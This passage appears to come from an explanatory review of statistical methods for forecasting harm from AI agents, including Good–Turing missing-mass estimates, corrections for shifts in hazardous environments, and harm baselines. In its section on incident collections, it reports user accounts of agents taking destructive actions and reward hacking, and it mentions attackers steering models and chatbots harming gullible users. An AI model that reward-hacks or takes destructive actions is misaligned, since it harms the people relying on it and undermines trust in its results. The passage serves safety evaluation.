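The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For misuse, with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, they were within that range 86 percent of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores did so in 72 percent. But the average error in the main experiment was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

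Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study shifts between them. Their forecasts therefore allow for a larger N but not for a different β. If hazardous queries become 30 times more common and nothing else changes, 1,000 deployment queries contain as many hazardous ones as 30,000 test queries. A developer who knew this factor of 30 could forecast for 30,000 queries, but the test data alone are not enough to estimate it.

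### Estimating what nobody has seen

A tester may also want to know how likely the agent is to fail in a way that has not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, approximates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a type absent from the sample. If f₁ types appear exactly once in n observations, the estimate is f₁/n. For example, if 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once each in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next test is 1.2 percent.

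To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability of type i. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is smaller by at most 1/n. Multiplying it by L gives the earlier formula for the expected harm from many separate flaws, so a tester can estimate that harm without knowing how common each hazard is.

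In Koopman's example of two self-driving cars, the first car meets each of its 100 kinds of surprise about ten times in a billion test miles. Almost no kind appears exactly once, so the estimated rate of unseen surprises is close to zero. The second car meets about 990 kinds exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.99 per million miles, almost exactly the rate that remains after the engineers have fixed everything they saw.

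Smaller samples give rougher estimates. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution, the expected squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 1,000 tests, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, about twice the 1.2 percent estimate. A looser guarantee, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), allows an error of 16 points with 1,000 tests at 95 percent confidence. Reducing this to one point takes about 257,000 tests. The actual error can be much smaller, but the tester does not know in advance whether her distribution is favourable.

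A tester who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will also tend to underestimate the harm, because she is likely to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore develops an upper limit that holds at every step at once, so that the tester can stop at any time.

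Their method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1 percent. With the largest bet the method uses, every test without a new kind of failure multiplies his money by 1.01, and every test with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1 percent or more, he cannot expect to make a profit, and his chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if he does reach $20, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 1 percent. This takes about 300 tests in a row without a new kind of failure, as in the rule of three. The actual method needs a longer run because it combines bets of many sizes and starts new ones at every test, to account for the chance of a new failure falling as testing continues.

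On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

The basic Good–Turing estimate describes only the distribution that the tests came from, so it no longer holds when the mix shifts. Suppose 1,000 tests include ten hazardous ones, and six of these each reveal a different kind of failure that appears nowhere else. If all other kinds appear more than once, the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of failure is 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent. But among the hazardous tests alone, it is 6/10, or 60 percent. If 30 percent of deployment environments are hazardous, the overall chance is about 18 percent, or 30 times the original estimate.

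A tester who knows β can make this correction, although an estimate from ten hazardous tests is very rough. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test and deployment distributions differ in a known way. But no weighting can account for a hazard that never occurs in the tests.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides environments into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate how much of a deployment consists of types with fewer than a set number of examples. In data from wearable motion sensors, dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types. With finer divisions, about 95 percent of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

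Pal and colleagues present this as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated the reported figures by setting each type's probability equal to its share of the sample. This gives every unseen type a probability of zero, so the 95 percent figure shows how thinly the data covered the types that did appear, not the share of types still missing.

### When the test contains too many hazards

Tests can also make harm look more common than it will be in deployment. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes a safety test for agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program looks for a way through a level and backs up to an earlier point whenever Mario dies. These points are boundary states, where a wrong move can make failure unavoidable. The test puts a trained agent in these states, or a few steps before or after them, and records how often it fails.

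The test avoids states from which no agent could escape, since failing there would reveal nothing about the agent. But every test starts close to disaster, so the failure rate is a conditional harm rate. The same is true of the lava maps and the all-distinguishing mazes in earlier sections. An agent with a conditional rate of 80 percent does harm in 80 percent of tests if they are all hazardous and in 40 percent if half are. If only 1 percent of deployment environments are hazardous, the agent does harm in 0.8 percent of them, so a 40 percent forecast would overestimate the harm by a factor of 50.

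Such tests still measure the relevant harm if someone can choose the environment. An attacker who knows which prompts make a model misbehave can send only those, so for that user β is close to 1, and average harm in ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger. Standard tests erred in the opposite direction when they missed the chatbots' targeted harm to gullible users.

### Counting incidents without counting uses

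Reports from real users avoid artificial test mixes, but they may be inaccurate. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild (2026), under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts and sorted by a language model. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions and 217 involve reward hacking, and some reports fall into more than one category. The site describes the entries as reports, not verified events.

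The collection does not include the number of times people used the agents, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. If the 121 incidents classified as severe came from a million uses, the rate would be about one in 8,000, and if they came from a billion, about one in 8 million. A rise in the number of reports could mean that agents had become worse, that people had started using them for riskier tasks, or that more people were using them.

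The proportions within the collection are also hard to interpret, because people probably report serious incidents more often than trivial ones. The collection has 121 severe incidents and 1,468 negligible ones, so 7.6 percent of the incidents in these two groups are severe. If users reported half of all severe incidents but only one in a hundred negligible ones, their true share would be less than 0.2 percent.

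Reward Hacking in the Wild is more useful as a source of hazards to test, because a single credible report can show that a kind of failure exists even if nobody knows how common it is. Testers can then estimate h by reproducing the situation many times, and β from records of how people use the agents.

### Harm compared with what

The severity labels in the collection raise the question of what counts as harm. As described earlier, Marklund and colleagues measure harm from the value with no agent deployed, which they call the baseline value, and not from the best possible value, as regret does. The choice of reference can determine whether an experiment detects the effect of a mix shift at all, as in this invented example:

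| | Ordinary environment | Hazardous environment |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible value | 12 | 9 |
| Value with no agent | 8 | 8 |
| Value with the agent | 10 | 7 |
| Regret | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from deploying the agent | +2 | −1 |

Average regret is 2 for any mix of environments. But deploying the agent raises average value by 1.97 if 1 percent of environments are hazardous, and lowers average value by 0.7 if 90 percent are. An experiment that reported only regret would not show this change from benefit to harm.

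To grade the severity of harm, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is the expected value of the trajectory with the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the true reward. If V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is η-catastrophic when

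V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

Any performance at or below the baseline counts as catastrophic at η = 0, while at η = 1 only performance no better than the orthogonal value counts. In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8, with about 4.1 from the good state people have already created and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is zero, so an agent would have to bring the value down to 3.9 or less to be half-catastrophic (η = 0.5).

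They chose this reference over the worst possible value because a misaligned agent is not necessarily malicious. They give the example of a player who has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft. A world of random blocks would be a catastrophe for the player because it would contain no city. The worst possible world might be a city in which every building looks like a giant spider, but an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would be unlikely to build one.

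The definition still averages over everything the designer is uncertain about before deployment, so it can hide rare disasters. Suppose the baseline value is 7.8 in every environment, and an agent achieves 8 in 99 percent of environments and 0 in the rest. Its average is 7.92, so its performance is not harmful by this definition, even though it loses all the value in 1 percent of environments. Comparing the agent with the baseline separately in hazardous environments would reveal the loss.
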